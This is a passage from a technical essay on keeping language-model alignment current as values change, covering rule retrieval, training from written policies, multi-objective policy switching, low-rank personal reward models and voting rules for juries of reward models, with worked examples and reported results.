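A developer can instead edit written rules, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and so can't cause forgetting. *Align on the Fly* (2023) introduced On-the-fly Preference Optimization, which involves no training despite its name. The method stores a large collection of rules outside the model and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the system converts it in the same way, finds the rules with the most similar numbers and adds them to the prompt. To update the system, the developer adds, rewrites or deletes rules.

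The collection held 957,778 rules. Nearly all were Chinese laws and regulations, and about 4,000 were moral rules from school textbooks, professional codes and a database of everyday norms. Fifteen language models were tested on multiple-choice questions. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 84.4 to 94.7 per cent on questions written from the stored laws, and from 57.2 to 62.3 per cent on questions like those in China's judicial examination.

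Everyday norms were harder. GPT-4 improved only from 56.1 to 56.6 per cent, and two of the fifteen models did worse with the rules, though two versions of Llama 2 gained more than 11 points. Unlike laws, which usually specify the cases they cover, a norm about behaviour at a party depends on who is there and how well they know each other. These are all 2023 models, and current ones would probably make better use of the rules they find. But the multiple-choice questions only test whether a model can apply a norm, so they don't show whether it would follow one in conversation.

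The search can fail to find the right rule. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the exact rule behind each legal question instead of letting the system search, accuracy rose to 97.8 per cent. Accuracy fell again when the retrieved passages became too long, so retrieving more text doesn't solve the problem. Searching also adds time and computing to each question. In the cost formula used earlier, this method has a very low *u* and a higher *q*.

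Looking up rules by location preserves disagreement between places, but not between people in the same place. If a legal question mentions a province, the system searches that province's laws along with the national ones, so users in two provinces can get different answers.

### Training from a written policy

Models don't always follow rules in a prompt, especially long ones. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, use a written policy to train the model, so that it no longer needs to read the policy when it answers. Their method has three steps:

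1. A strong language model reads the policy and writes requests that would violate it.
2. The model being updated answers each request twice, once with the policy in its prompt and once without. The method keeps the requests for which the policy makes the most difference.
3. Training adjusts the model without the policy until its word choices match those of the model that can see it.

No people have to write answers or compare them. Wu and colleagues tested the method on safety policies, with these results for Qwen2.5 7B:

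| Version | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless but alarming-looking requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.5% | 94.4% |
| Policy in the prompt | 19.3% | 85.2% |
| Trained on model-written safe answers | 8.0% | 81.6% |
| PolicyAlign | 7.0% | 88.8% |

PolicyAlign blocked more harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones than either alternative. It left the model's general knowledge almost unchanged, while training on written answers reduced it by about six points. Both safety and knowledge are easier to preserve when the model learns from its own answers than when it imitates someone else's.

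A policy against helping with crimes is fairly uncontroversial, and success mostly means refusing the right requests. Wu and colleagues assume that the policy is clear, but acknowledge that real policies can be long, ambiguous or partly contradictory, in which case somebody has to interpret them before training starts. The method also gives up a major advantage of looking rules up. Because the policy is trained into the weights, the developer can't withdraw it by deleting a paragraph, and the side effects of further training become possible again.

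### The companies' own rule documents

Anthropic and OpenAI publish long documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic released a constitution for its Claude models in 2023 and a much longer replacement in January 2026, which it said it would continue to revise. OpenAI has published dated versions of its Model Spec since May 2024. Both companies use these documents in training, so revising the text doesn't immediately change models already in use.

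The public has had some say in the principles that AI companies write for their models. In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results and later added a principle from the exercise, about respecting disability rights, to Claude's constitution. In August 2025, OpenAI compared the views of more than 1,000 people around the world with its Model Spec. It adopted some of the changes their answers suggested and rejected others.

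In both cases, company staff decided what to do with the public's answers. The consultations also recorded opinion at only one point in time. To keep up with changing values, a company would have to repeat them and explain how shifts in the results change the written rules.

### Who settles the disagreement

Written rules are the fastest way to update a system because changing a sentence takes minutes. But as with TRACE's policies, somebody has to decide what the text says before the model sees it. If the co-operative's rule is "advise members that dogs are not welcome", it doesn't reflect the views of the 45 per cent who would allow dogs.

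A rule can describe the disagreement itself. For example, "Explain both positions, and say that 45 per cent of members favour allowing dogs" would produce an Overton-pluralistic answer with accurate figures. Both companies' documents contain broadly similar instructions to present several perspectives on contested questions. However, an instruction to be balanced doesn't specify which positions to include, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training, which may be out of date. A rule that includes figures needs a new survey and an edit every time opinion changes.

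This is manageable for one question about dogs, but a general-purpose assistant deals with thousands of contested questions, and its developer can't write a paragraph with current figures for each. She will write general principles instead, and people who disagree about dogs may well disagree about what "be considerate of other residents" implies for dogs.

Anyone can read written rules and compare two versions, an advantage that none of the training methods share. This makes written rules suitable for the fixed commitments a developer makes on her own authority.

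### Choosing among policies trained in advance

In *Adaptive Alignment*, Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) propose training the system before values change. They use multi-objective reinforcement learning, which keeps a separate score for each objective instead of adding the scores together. This produces a set of policies (trained ways of behaving, not written documents), each the best available for a different balance of objectives. When preferences change, the system switches to another policy. Harland and colleagues stress that this isn't learning, because the policies stay the same.

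Suppose the city's developer has trained three policies and scored each on two objectives, access for cars and space for pedestrians. The simplest way to choose is to weight the objectives by how much each matters to residents and pick the policy with the highest total score. The figures are illustrative.

| Policy | Car access | Pedestrian space | Total, weighted 80–20 | Total, weighted 60–40 | Total, weighted 30–70 |
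|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | **7.6** | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 6.2 | **6.4** | 6.7 |
| C | 2 | 9 | 3.4 | 4.8 | **6.9** |

If residents used to weight pedestrian space at 70 per cent and now weight it at 40, the city switches from policy C to policy B. The switch is immediate and requires almost no resources, and the city can reverse it if it turns out to be wrong.

Weighted totals can exclude compromises, which is a weakness for pluralism. If B scored 5 on each objective, it would never win, whatever the weights, because either A or C would always have at least 5.5. Yet B might be the only option that both drivers and pedestrians would accept. Harland and colleagues allow for other ways of choosing, such as requiring a minimum score on every objective. With a minimum of 4, only B would qualify.

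Harland and colleagues' system is meant to infer preferences from a user's reactions, such as facial expressions and tone of voice, so that users don't have to fill in a questionnaire. It starts with a default policy, watches how the user responds, estimates which objective it got wrong and moves to a better-fitting policy, either directly or in small steps. But a frown can mean that the answer was wrong, that it was right but unwelcome, or that something unrelated is bothering the user. The system also has to get something wrong before it can adapt, and Harland and colleagues say that it may owe users an explanation or some form of repair.

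Each user can have their own stored policy, which preserves disagreement between people who use the system separately. For a shared decision, such as which streets to close, the city still has to combine everyone's weights into one set. Freedman's reward basis also weights components fixed in advance, but it fits a separate set of weights for each person before any decision is made.

Most of the work comes at the start. If the developer trains a policy for each combination of weights in steps of 10 per cent, two objectives need 11 policies, three need 66 and five need 1,001. She can train fewer and blend them, but the blends may behave less predictably. Harland and colleagues describe a framework but report no experiments, so their paper doesn't show how well the approach would work with a language model and real users.

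The approach fails when people start to care about something that was never an objective. If noise becomes the main complaint about the city's streets, the developer can look for whichever of the three policies happens to produce the least noise. But none of them learned to trade noise against access or space, and changing the weights won't produce a policy that can. Harland and colleagues suggest that users' reactions might reveal that an objective is missing. The developer would then have to define it and train new policies, with the costs and risks of further training.

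### The methods compared

| Method | What changes | New data needed | Cost | Is disagreement preserved? | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | The model's weights | New comparisons, or old ones sorted under a new policy | Training for every update, and usually annotation | No, comparisons are pooled | Forgets skills, retains old values or alters behaviour in other contexts |
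| Rules looked up for each question | A collection of texts | Revised rules | Very cheap updates, extra work on every query | Only if the rules describe it | Finds the wrong rule, or the rule is vague |
| Training from a written policy | The model's weights | A revised policy | Training for every update, no annotation | Only if the policy describes it | Policy is ambiguous, or training has side effects |
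| Reweighted objectives | Which trained policy is in use | Users' reactions or stated priorities | Expensive to build, very cheap to update | Between separate users, but not in shared decisions | The new value was never an objective |

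## Fitting a few weights per person over fixed reward functions

The APA pipeline, Freedman's method for adaptive pluralistic alignment, also relies on reweighting and has three stages. First, the developer uses comparisons from many people to learn a small set of shared scoring functions and each person's weights on them, which together form that person's reward model. Second, when someone asks the system a question, a language model writes several candidate answers, and a jury of these reward models ranks them and votes for a winner. Third, as values change, new participants compare answers to a selection of the original questions, and the developer fits weights for these participants and adds their reward models to the pool of possible jurors. The language model and the scoring functions never change, so an update consists only of new weights.

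### Shared functions and personal weights

Freedman's first stage uses low-rank reward modelling, which Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, developed to personalise language models. It starts from an existing reward model. Before such a model produces a score, it converts the question and answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text. Bose and colleagues leave that part unchanged and replace the single score with several, each a different weighted sum of the embedding's 4,096 numbers. These scoring functions are the reward basis, and everyone shares them. With *B* functions, person *i*'s reward for answer *y* to question *x* is

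$$r_i(x,y) = w_{i1}R_1(x,y) + w_{i2}R_2(x,y) + \dots + w_{iB}R_B(x,y)$$

The $R$s are the shared functions and the $w$s are the person's annotator weights. If one function happened to measure brevity and another formality, someone who likes short, casual answers would have a high weight on the first and a low weight on the second. Recommender systems use the same idea to predict a viewer's rating of a film from other people's ratings.

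The method requires very little storage. With six reward functions, the weights for 1,000 people are 6,000 numbers, or about 24 kilobytes at four bytes each. The basis adds 24,576 numbers. A developer can reverse an update by deleting the new people's weights.

To learn the functions and the weights together, Bose and colleagues minimise

$$\sum_{i} \frac{1}{|D_i|} \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-) \in D_i} \log\left(1 + e^{-[r_i(x,y^+) - r_i(x,y^-)]}\right)$$

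$D_i$ is the set of comparisons person *i* made, $y^+$ is the answer they chose, and $y^-$ is the one they rejected. The logarithm comes from the Bradley-Terry formula. It is 0.69 when the two answers have equal rewards and approaches zero as the chosen answer's lead grows. Dividing by $|D_i|$ gives everyone the same influence on the basis. Freedman's version leaves out this division, so a person who makes 200 comparisons has ten times the influence of one who makes 20.

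For a newcomer, the developer freezes the functions and fits only the weights. Freedman's formula is

$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_{w} \sum_{j} \log\left(1 + e^{-w \cdot d_j}\right) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

Here $d_j$ lists how much higher the chosen answer in comparison *j* scored on each function, and $w \cdot d_j$ is the resulting difference in reward. The last term penalizes large weights. With only a few comparisons, some set of weights can easily predict all of a newcomer's choices correctly. Doubling those weights would then always improve the fit, so without the penalty they would grow without limit. The penalty also ensures that there is always exactly one best set of weights.

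Fitting weights for new people takes little computation. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) reports that three methods that do this, including LoRe, take 83 to 114 milliseconds per person. At that speed, fitting 1,000 newcomers takes less than two minutes, so participants' time is nearly all that an update requires.

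### A newcomer's first three comparisons

Suppose the basis has two functions. One scores how much an answer shows care for people, and the other scores how much it defers to authority. A new resident of the city compares three pairs of answers.

| Comparison | Care, chosen minus rejected | Authority, chosen minus rejected | Care weight so far | Authority weight so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | 0 | 0.52 | 0 |
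| 2 | 0 | −2 | 0.52 | −0.52 |
| 3 | −1 | −2 | 0.39 | −0.80 |

The first choice shows that she values care, and the second shows that she dislikes deference. In the third, she accepts a less caring answer to get a less deferential one, so the authority weight grows and the care weight shrinks.

The table uses a λ of 0.5, as Freedman does. At that value the fitted weights obey a simple rule:

$$\hat{w} = \sum_j (1 - p_j)\, d_j$$

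where $p_j$ is the probability that the fitted weights give to the choice she actually made. Each comparison pulls the weights towards the answer she chose, and unlikely choices pull harder. After three comparisons, the probabilities are 0.69, 0.83 and 0.77. The care weight is therefore 0.31 × 2 − 0.23 × 1, or 0.39.

The weights also predict choices she hasn't made yet. If one answer scores 2 points higher on care and 1 point lower on authority than another, its reward is higher by 0.39 × 2 + 0.80, or about 1.6, which gives an 83 per cent chance that she prefers it.

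LoRe has no penalty at this step and instead requires her weights to be at least zero and add up to 1. Its best fit gives care a weight of 1 and authority a weight of 0, which gives her second choice a probability of 50 per cent and her third only 27 per cent. To represent her dislike of deference, LoRe would need another function that rewards defiance. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial people with opposed tastes in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. A single function with positive and negative weights predicted 89 per cent of choices, while LoRe predicted 51 per cent with one function and needed two to reach 89. Freedman, a co-author of that paper, also allows negative weights in the APA pipeline.

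### LoRe's results and their correction

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on people whose comparisons they had not used to learn the basis. PersonalLLM simulates people by mixing the scores of ten reward models. The Reddit data records paid workers' preferences between summaries of posts. In PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with 21 language models and rated their answers. The table gives the percentage of new people's choices that each method predicted correctly.

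| Dataset | New people | Comparisons from each | Existing reward model | One model trained on everyone | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most varied tastes | 1,000 | 9 | 76.1 | 86.4 | 86.5 | 86.5 | 93.3 |
| Reddit summaries | 20 | 50 | 57.3 | 64.3 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 66.7 |
| PRISM | 643 | about 4 | 57.3 | 61.0 | 58.2 | 59.0 | 71.0 |

Two other personalisation methods are VPL, which condenses a person's choices into a hidden code, and PAL, which scores an answer by its distance from the person's ideal.

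LoRe's PRISM result, in which about four comparisons per person seemed to add ten points of accuracy, has not held up. It had looked like the best evidence that updates need little data. Eldagla and colleagues could not reproduce LoRe's published accuracies, and their correspondence with Bose and colleagues indicates that a bug in the data-preparation code had affected those figures. Lee and colleagues also reran LoRe with a different, smaller underlying model. On PRISM it predicted 59.7 per cent of new people's choices, against 60.2 for one model trained on everyone. It was also behind on PersonalLLM, by 88.6 to 90.5, and slightly ahead on the Reddit data, by 61.0 to 60.4. Lee and colleagues' own method, which also estimates how uncertain each person's weights are, reached 61.6 on PRISM, 1.4 points above the shared model.

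To measure what the personal weights contribute, Eldagla and colleagues then split each person's weights into a part common to the whole population and a personal deviation, and tested the model with and without the deviations. For 200 people from Community Alignment, a dataset covering five countries, the common part raised accuracy from 64 to 67 per cent. Removing the deviations changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, even though the typical person had made 225 comparisons. The deviations gave no reliable benefit on PRISM either.

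They also fitted deviations for 60 people from Community Alignment whom the model had not seen, using 5, 10, 25 or 50 comparisons from each. The result was never better than giving all of them the common weights, and with five comparisons it was 1.2 points worse. For these people, the common weights beat the existing reward model by 2.9 points.

The method detected individual differences well when the researchers put them there, which is evidence against the explanation that it can't detect them. Among artificial people with conflicting tastes, a person's own weights did 40 points better than somebody else's. When the researchers added an artificial preference to PRISM's embeddings, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent. They caution that real differences could still be too weak to find, or present in a form the method misses.

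The embeddings may be part of the trouble. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) learned shared functions, called reward features, by retraining a language model on data that recorded who made each choice. With ten comparisons from each simulated newcomer, they used these features to predict about 70 per cent of choices correctly. Fitting personal weights instead to the internal features of a reward model trained on pooled choices brought no improvement. LoRe's embeddings also come from an existing reward model trained on pooled choices, so they may already lack much of the information that distinguishes one person from another.

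For the APA pipeline, this problem is more basic than any change in values. If personal weights add nothing, a jury of 30 is roughly 30 copies of the average person with some random error. Such a jury could still follow a shift that the whole population shares, but it would not represent the people who disagree with it. A developer can check for this by predicting each participant's choices with another randomly chosen participant's weights, which should lower accuracy if the weights are personal.

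### Ten well-chosen comparisons

Freedman expects updates to need little data because Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) report in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* that about ten comparisons can be enough. Most of their evidence comes from people simulated by language models. In one test, each of 84 simulated people had two traits, such as liking long answers. Answers tailored to a simulated newcomer beat untailored ones 77 per cent of the time after five comparisons, 83 per cent after ten and 85 per cent after twenty. In another test, with 40 comparisons per person, using more than six shared reward functions improved results little.

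The method needs so few comparisons partly because it chooses them one at a time. After each comparison, it estimates how uncertain the person's weights still are and looks for the pair of responses whose difference in reward that uncertainty makes hardest to predict. If the resident has answered several questions about authority and none about care, the next pair will differ mainly in care. Fifteen comparisons chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 chosen at random.

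The evaluation also included 28 volunteers, who each made 15 comparisons to fit their weights and then judged 15 more pairs, choosing between GPT-4o's default answer and one tailored to them. They preferred the tailored answer 67 per cent of the time, with a margin of about 10 points either way. But the default answer is a weak baseline. If most volunteers liked more detail, one set of weights for everybody might have done just as well. The functions also came from simulated preferences for things like length and formality, so we can infer little about moral disagreements from the result.

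### How many people the basis needs

Ten comparisons are for fitting a newcomer to a basis that already exists. Learning the basis takes far more data, and Barreto and colleagues work out how its reliability depends on the number of people. Suppose *m* people make *n* comparisons each. For any given model, the gap between its average error on this data and its average error across the whole population is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no larger than

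$$\frac{1}{3m}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18gm\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}\right], \qquad g = \ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

$V_{\text{within}}$ measures how much the model's error varies between comparisons by the same person, and $V_{\text{between}}$ measures how much its average error varies from person to person. Collecting more comparisons per person reduces only the first. The table shows the limit for illustrative values of $V_{\text{within}} = 0.04$ and $V_{\text{between}} = 0.01$, with δ at 5 per cent and errors measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

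| People | Comparisons each | Largest likely gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.047 |
| 100 | unlimited | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.020 |

A thousand people who each make one comparison give a better guarantee than a hundred people who each answer unlimited questions. A second result covers the model that fits the data best, but its bound has an extra term that grows slowly with the number of models under consideration. In practice the developer needs more than one comparison from each person, because a single choice reveals almost nothing about that person's weights. But the bound is another reason to save money by asking each person fewer questions rather than recruiting fewer people.

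The guarantee holds only if the people in the data and the people the model will serve come from the same population. The experiments also assume this. Bose and colleagues split each dataset's participants into two groups at random, and Barreto and colleagues drew their 500 test users from the same distribution as the training users. Both therefore test whether the method works for new people, but not whether it works as values change over time. Lee and colleagues leave adaptation to changing preferences for future work. *PEARL* (2026) addresses drift with a method for selective forgetting when only some preferences change, but it uses PRISM, which was collected in a single round and can't show how a population's views differ years later.

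### Values outside the basis

The APA pipeline assumes that future values will be new mixtures of the old reward functions. Mathematically, they must lie in the span of these basis functions, which is the set of all rewards that some choice of weights can produce.

Suppose the city's basis still has only the two functions for care and authority, with care meaning care for people. Over the next decade, residents come to value animal welfare. Somebody asks the assistant which eggs the school canteen should buy. One candidate answer recommends eggs from free-range hens and the other eggs from caged hens, and the two are otherwise alike. They have the same care score and the same authority score, so for a resident with any weights at all,

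$$w \cdot d = w_{\text{care}} \times 0 + w_{\text{authority}} \times 0 = 0, \qquad P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{0}} = 0.5$$

Even if 90 per cent of residents prefer the free-range answer, every personal reward model gives both answers the same score. Asking more people or asking each person more questions doesn't help, because a comparison like this adds log 2 (0.69) to the fitting formula whatever the weights are. It therefore has no effect on the weights, and you can't tell from them that anything is missing.

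Real answers usually differ in several respects, and the fitted weights can then predict worse than chance. Suppose the answer favouring free-range eggs scores 1 point lower on care because the eggs cost families more. A newcomer chooses it in three such comparisons for the sake of the hens. With λ at 0.5, her fitted care weight is −0.88. On a question about people's safety, the model would give an 85 per cent chance that she prefers an answer scoring 2 points *lower* on care. Her answers to other questions would dilute the error, but the choices she made for the hens would still lower her care weight, as if she cared less about people.

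A broad enough function might cover the new value by accident. Freedman's simulated experiment uses six moral dimensions from psychology as its basis and defines care as a concern with "avoiding emotional and physical damage to another individual". If a hen counts as an individual, the free-range answer gets a higher care score and the prediction improves. But then people and animals share one weight, so the model can't represent someone who cares a lot about one and little about the other. The experiment can't test how well an old basis fits new values, because every simulated person's values mix the same six dimensions.

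Researchers who teach robots from human feedback ran into this problem earlier. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) points out that choosing a finite set of features rules out most possible rewards. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) argues that a robot shouldn't be limited to the features it already knows when a person's corrections match none of them.

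How often the assumption will fail depends on how values change. Many changes shift the balance of an existing dispute, as with same-sex marriage, which Americans already disagreed about in 1996. A basis learned from comparisons on that subject could have included a function that separated the two sides, and the later rise in support would then have been a change in weights. So an old basis might be able to represent even a very large and fast change of opinion, but it is much less likely to represent a dispute that didn't exist when the developer collected the data.

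In LoRe's design, adding a seventh function to the basis takes another 4,096 numbers on top of the same embedding and leaves the language model unchanged. Most of the work is collecting comparisons on the new subject from many people. Existing jurors would also have no weight on the new function until they answered some of the new questions. The embedding has to represent the difference between the two kinds of egg, which seems likely for hens but less likely for something that appeared after the underlying model was trained.

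### Questions that nobody asked

Even if the basis does include a function for animal welfare, the pipeline can miss the change, because new participants answer a selection of the original questions. The six questions used for fitting in Freedman's experiment are about blasphemy, children's obedience, redistribution of wealth, loyalty to one's nation, punishment and divorce. None of the candidate answers takes a position on animals, so both answers in a pair always get the same animal-welfare score. The penalty therefore sets everyone's weight on that function to exactly zero, even a lifelong vegetarian's.

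Freedman chose topics on which she expected values to vary. A language model generated the questions and a person filtered them. She suggests that future work use active learning, as Shenfeld and colleagues do, to pick the most informative questions. That would make better use of people's time, but it can't find a value outside the basis. Shenfeld and colleagues' rule favours pairs of answers whose predicted difference in reward is uncertain. If two answers differ only in animal welfare, and no reward function in the basis covers it, the predicted difference is zero whatever the person's weights, so the rule would choose that pair last.

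*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), another robotics paper, offers a partial remedy. It builds on evidence that patterns in a robot's teaching data can reveal which features the data leaves unclear, and it directs the next questions to those features. A city could use the same approach to notice that its questions had never tested the animal-welfare function. But the method starts from a list of candidate features, so it would find this gap only if someone had already put animal welfare on the list.

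The developer doesn't have to reuse old questions, since the functions can score any text. Repeating some of them lets her compare rounds, and new ones cost the same per comparison. The best source of new questions is probably residents' complaints and the questions they put to the assistant, which would reveal a dispute about eggs sooner than a developer's guess about which values are likely to change.

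### An alarm for relearning the basis

Neither Freedman nor Bose and colleagues say when a developer should stop refitting weights and relearn the reward functions. The mathematics suggests a way to tell, though this is an inference and not a published or tested method. At each update, the developer would add questions on subjects that have recently become contentious, fit each participant's weights to some of their answers to both old and new questions, and use those weights to predict the rest. If the existing functions still suffice, the predictions should be about as accurate on the new questions as on the old. If the functions are missing something, accuracy on the new questions should stay low even though the weights were fitted partly to answers to them.

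Low accuracy has other possible causes, so she should also put some questions to the same people twice. The figures below are illustrative.

| Correct on old questions | Correct on new questions | Same answer when asked again | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 73% | 85% | The basis still fits |
| 75% | 53% | 85% | The basis lacks a function |
| 75% | 53% | 56% | People have no settled view on the new questions |
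| 54% | 53% | 85% | The basis never captured people's preferences |

In the second case, the developer could learn an extra function from half the participants' answers to the new questions and test it on the other half. If accuracy rises, relearning the basis is worthwhile.

She should calculate accuracy separately for each topic. If 5 of 100 new questions are about animals, and the model predicts those at chance and the rest with 70 per cent accuracy, its overall accuracy is still 69 per cent. Each topic also needs several questions, because one badly worded pair could set off the alarm by itself.

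With present methods, the alarm would be hard to read. Accuracy on real people's choices is mostly between 60 and 67 per cent in the recent tests, so even a basis that works beats a coin toss by only 10 to 17 points. *PEARL*, whose learning adapts to prediction errors, relies on a similar signal. The alarm also can only go off for subjects that someone has thought to include.

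## Choosing an answer by a jury of reward models

Fitting weights gives the developer a reward model for each participant, but the assistant still has to give one answer. In the second stage of the APA pipeline, which Freedman calls democratic filtering, those reward models vote on the answer each time somebody asks a question.

### From ten answers to one

Suppose a resident asks the city's assistant whether the city should have more car-free streets. The pipeline takes four steps:

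1. The language model writes several candidate answers, ten in Freedman's experiment. The developer prompts it for answers that appeal to different moral concerns, since ten versions of one opinion would leave nothing to vote on.
2. The pipeline draws a jury from the pool of personal reward models.
3. Each juror's reward model scores every candidate and ranks them from best to worst.
4. A voting rule turns the rankings into one winner, which the resident sees.

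The people behind the reward models take no part in the vote.

Nearly all the cost comes from writing the candidates. At the token price used earlier, nine extra answers cost about 4 cents. A shared underlying model also has to read all ten answers to produce their embeddings and their scores on the reward functions. The jury's own scoring then takes very little compute. With six reward functions, a juror's score for one answer takes six multiplications, so 30 jurors score ten answers with 1,800. The resident also waits longer, because the vote can't start until the last candidate is finished.

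### Four voting rules

The pipeline works with any voting rule, and Freedman compares four. Plurality counts only first choices, and the answer with the most of them wins. A Borda count gives points by rank. With three answers, a juror's first choice gets two points, the second gets one and the last gets none. Instant-runoff voting removes the answer with the fewest first choices and passes those votes to each juror's next choice, repeating this until one answer has a majority. Copeland's method compares every pair of answers and picks the one that wins the most comparisons.

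The rules can disagree even with a small jury and three answers. Suppose 11 jurors rank the three positions on car-free streets like this:

| Jurors | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Expand broadly | Expand with exemptions | Keep car access |
| 4 | Keep car access | Expand with exemptions | Expand broadly |
| 2 | Expand with exemptions | Keep car access | Expand broadly |

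Each answer then wins under at least one rule.

| Rule | Expand broadly | Expand with exemptions | Keep car access | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 5 votes | 2 votes | 4 votes | Expand broadly |
| Borda count | 10 points | 13 points | 10 points | Expand with exemptions |
| Instant runoff | 5 votes in the last round | Removed first | 6 votes in the last round | Keep car access |
| Copeland | 0 contests won | 2 contests won | 1 contest won | Expand with exemptions |

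Plurality picks the answer that six of the 11 jurors like least and that would lose a head-to-head vote against either of the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* calls this the rule's most pervasive problem. Instant runoff has a different fault. It eliminates the exemptions answer in the first round because too few jurors rank it first, although that answer would beat broad expansion by 6 to 5 and car access by 7 to 4.

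An answer that beats every other in a head-to-head vote is called a Condorcet winner, after the 18th-century French theorist who thought it should always be chosen. Copeland's method always picks such an answer when one exists. Sometimes none does, because one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. Copeland's method then produces a tie. Freedman's code breaks ties in favour of the lowest-numbered answer, so the order of the list can decide the result.

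### Near-duplicate answers

Language models often write the same answer several times in slightly different words. Suppose the model argues for broad expansion twice, and the five supporters of expansion split three to two between the versions. Keeping car access then wins under plurality with four votes, even though no voter's view about streets has changed.

Freedman uses instant runoff as her main rule because it is immune to this effect of duplicate answers. In the example, keeping car access wins the runoff with or without the duplicate. Adding it makes the second version of broad expansion and the exemptions answer tie for last place with two votes each. Freedman's variant of the rule, parallel-universe tie-breaking, runs the count once for each possible removal, and car access wins both times.

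Near-duplicates can also distort a Borda count, but there they help the answer they resemble. Suppose six of 11 jurors in the housing co-operative would allow dogs and five would ban them. With only those two answers, allowing dogs wins. If the model adds a third answer, a ban with fines, the six rank it last and the five rank it just below the plain ban. Allowing dogs then gets 12 points, the plain ban 16 and the ban with fines 5. The co-operative bans dogs against the wishes of a majority because adding a less popular version of the ban gave the plain ban extra points.

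The guarantee for instant runoff covers only perfect duplicates, which every juror ranks next to each other. Delemazure (2026) proves in *Independence of Approximate Clones* that it can fail for near-duplicates when there are four or more candidates. In one of the paper's examples, 25 of 29 jurors rank answers A and B next to each other. A wins when both are on the list, but if the developer deletes either one as redundant, a different answer, D, wins by 15 to 14.

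Such cases may be uncommon. Delemazure also examined real votes, including 2,581 in which five people ranked four statements written by a language model. The closer two candidates were to being perfect duplicates, the less often removing one changed the outcome, especially under rules with the guarantee. Another point in favor of Copeland's method is that when one answer beats all the others head to head, adding or removing a losing near-duplicate can't change the winner.

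### The vote hidden in ordinary RLHF

Ordinary RLHF has no jury, but Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that its pooled reward model ranks answers in the order of their Borda counts. The reason is visible in a condition that the best-fitting scores satisfy for every answer *y*, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, use in their version of the proof:

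$$\sum_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z) = \sum_{z \neq y} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(z))}}$$

$P(y \succ z)$ is the share of people who prefer *y* to *z*. Adding these shares over all other answers *z* gives *y*'s Borda count divided by the number of people. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts the right-hand side from the scores, and it increases with $r(y)$. An answer with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score.

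A pooled reward model fitted to the 11 jurors' views on streets would score the exemptions answer 0.37 above each of the other two. It would score keeping car access and broad expansion equally, although six jurors prefer the first and five prefer the second.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn evenly at random, and a score for each answer that can take any value, but real training meets none of these conditions. Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model with limited flexibility can rank an answer below one that every annotator likes less, which a Borda count never does. If developers first reduce the judgments on each pair to the majority's choice, as many do, the result is Copeland's method instead. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites work showing that the implicit voting rule also changes when only one person judges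 each pair.

DPO follows the Borda order only under further conditions. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) states the equivalence for complete rankings and a starting model that gives every answer the same probability. If the starting model gives some answers a higher probability than others, that affects which answer ranks first. So "RLHF is a Borda count" describes an ideal case, and actual systems may use a rule that nobody has identified.

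Researchers disagree about whether a Borda count is a bad rule. Halpern and colleagues observe that it favours answers most people find acceptable over answers that a narrow majority loves and everyone else hates. That could suit a public assistant, though it may also favour bland answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists three drawbacks: a Borda count can dilute a majority's strong preference, smooth away a minority's, and reward people for labelling strategically. In the dog example, the six who want dogs could pretend to like the plain ban least. The ban would then get 10 points and allowing dogs would get 12, so allowing dogs would win.

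A jury doesn't correct every fault of pooled training. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so RLHF teaches the chatbot to mention them less. The poorer students lose much more from this than the majority gains. If 80 per cent of users are well off, a representative jury of 30 has about 24 jurors that represent well-off users. When the jury chooses between an answer that mentions the grants and one that doesn't, all four rules reduce to a majority vote and give the same result as RLHF.

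A ranking doesn't show how much a juror cares about the answers. Adding up the reward models' scores instead of counting votes wouldn't reliably fix this, because the size of a person's scores partly reflects how consistently they chose in the comparisons. Someone who cares deeply but wavers could end up with smaller scores than someone who cares little and always picks the shorter answer.

A developer can also choose the voting rule deliberately without a jury. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) design training formulas whose best solutions match other classical voting rules. This avoids writing ten answers to every query, but it fixes the rule during training. With a jury, the developer can change the rule without retraining anything and can count the same ballots in several ways.

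### Jurors from three centuries

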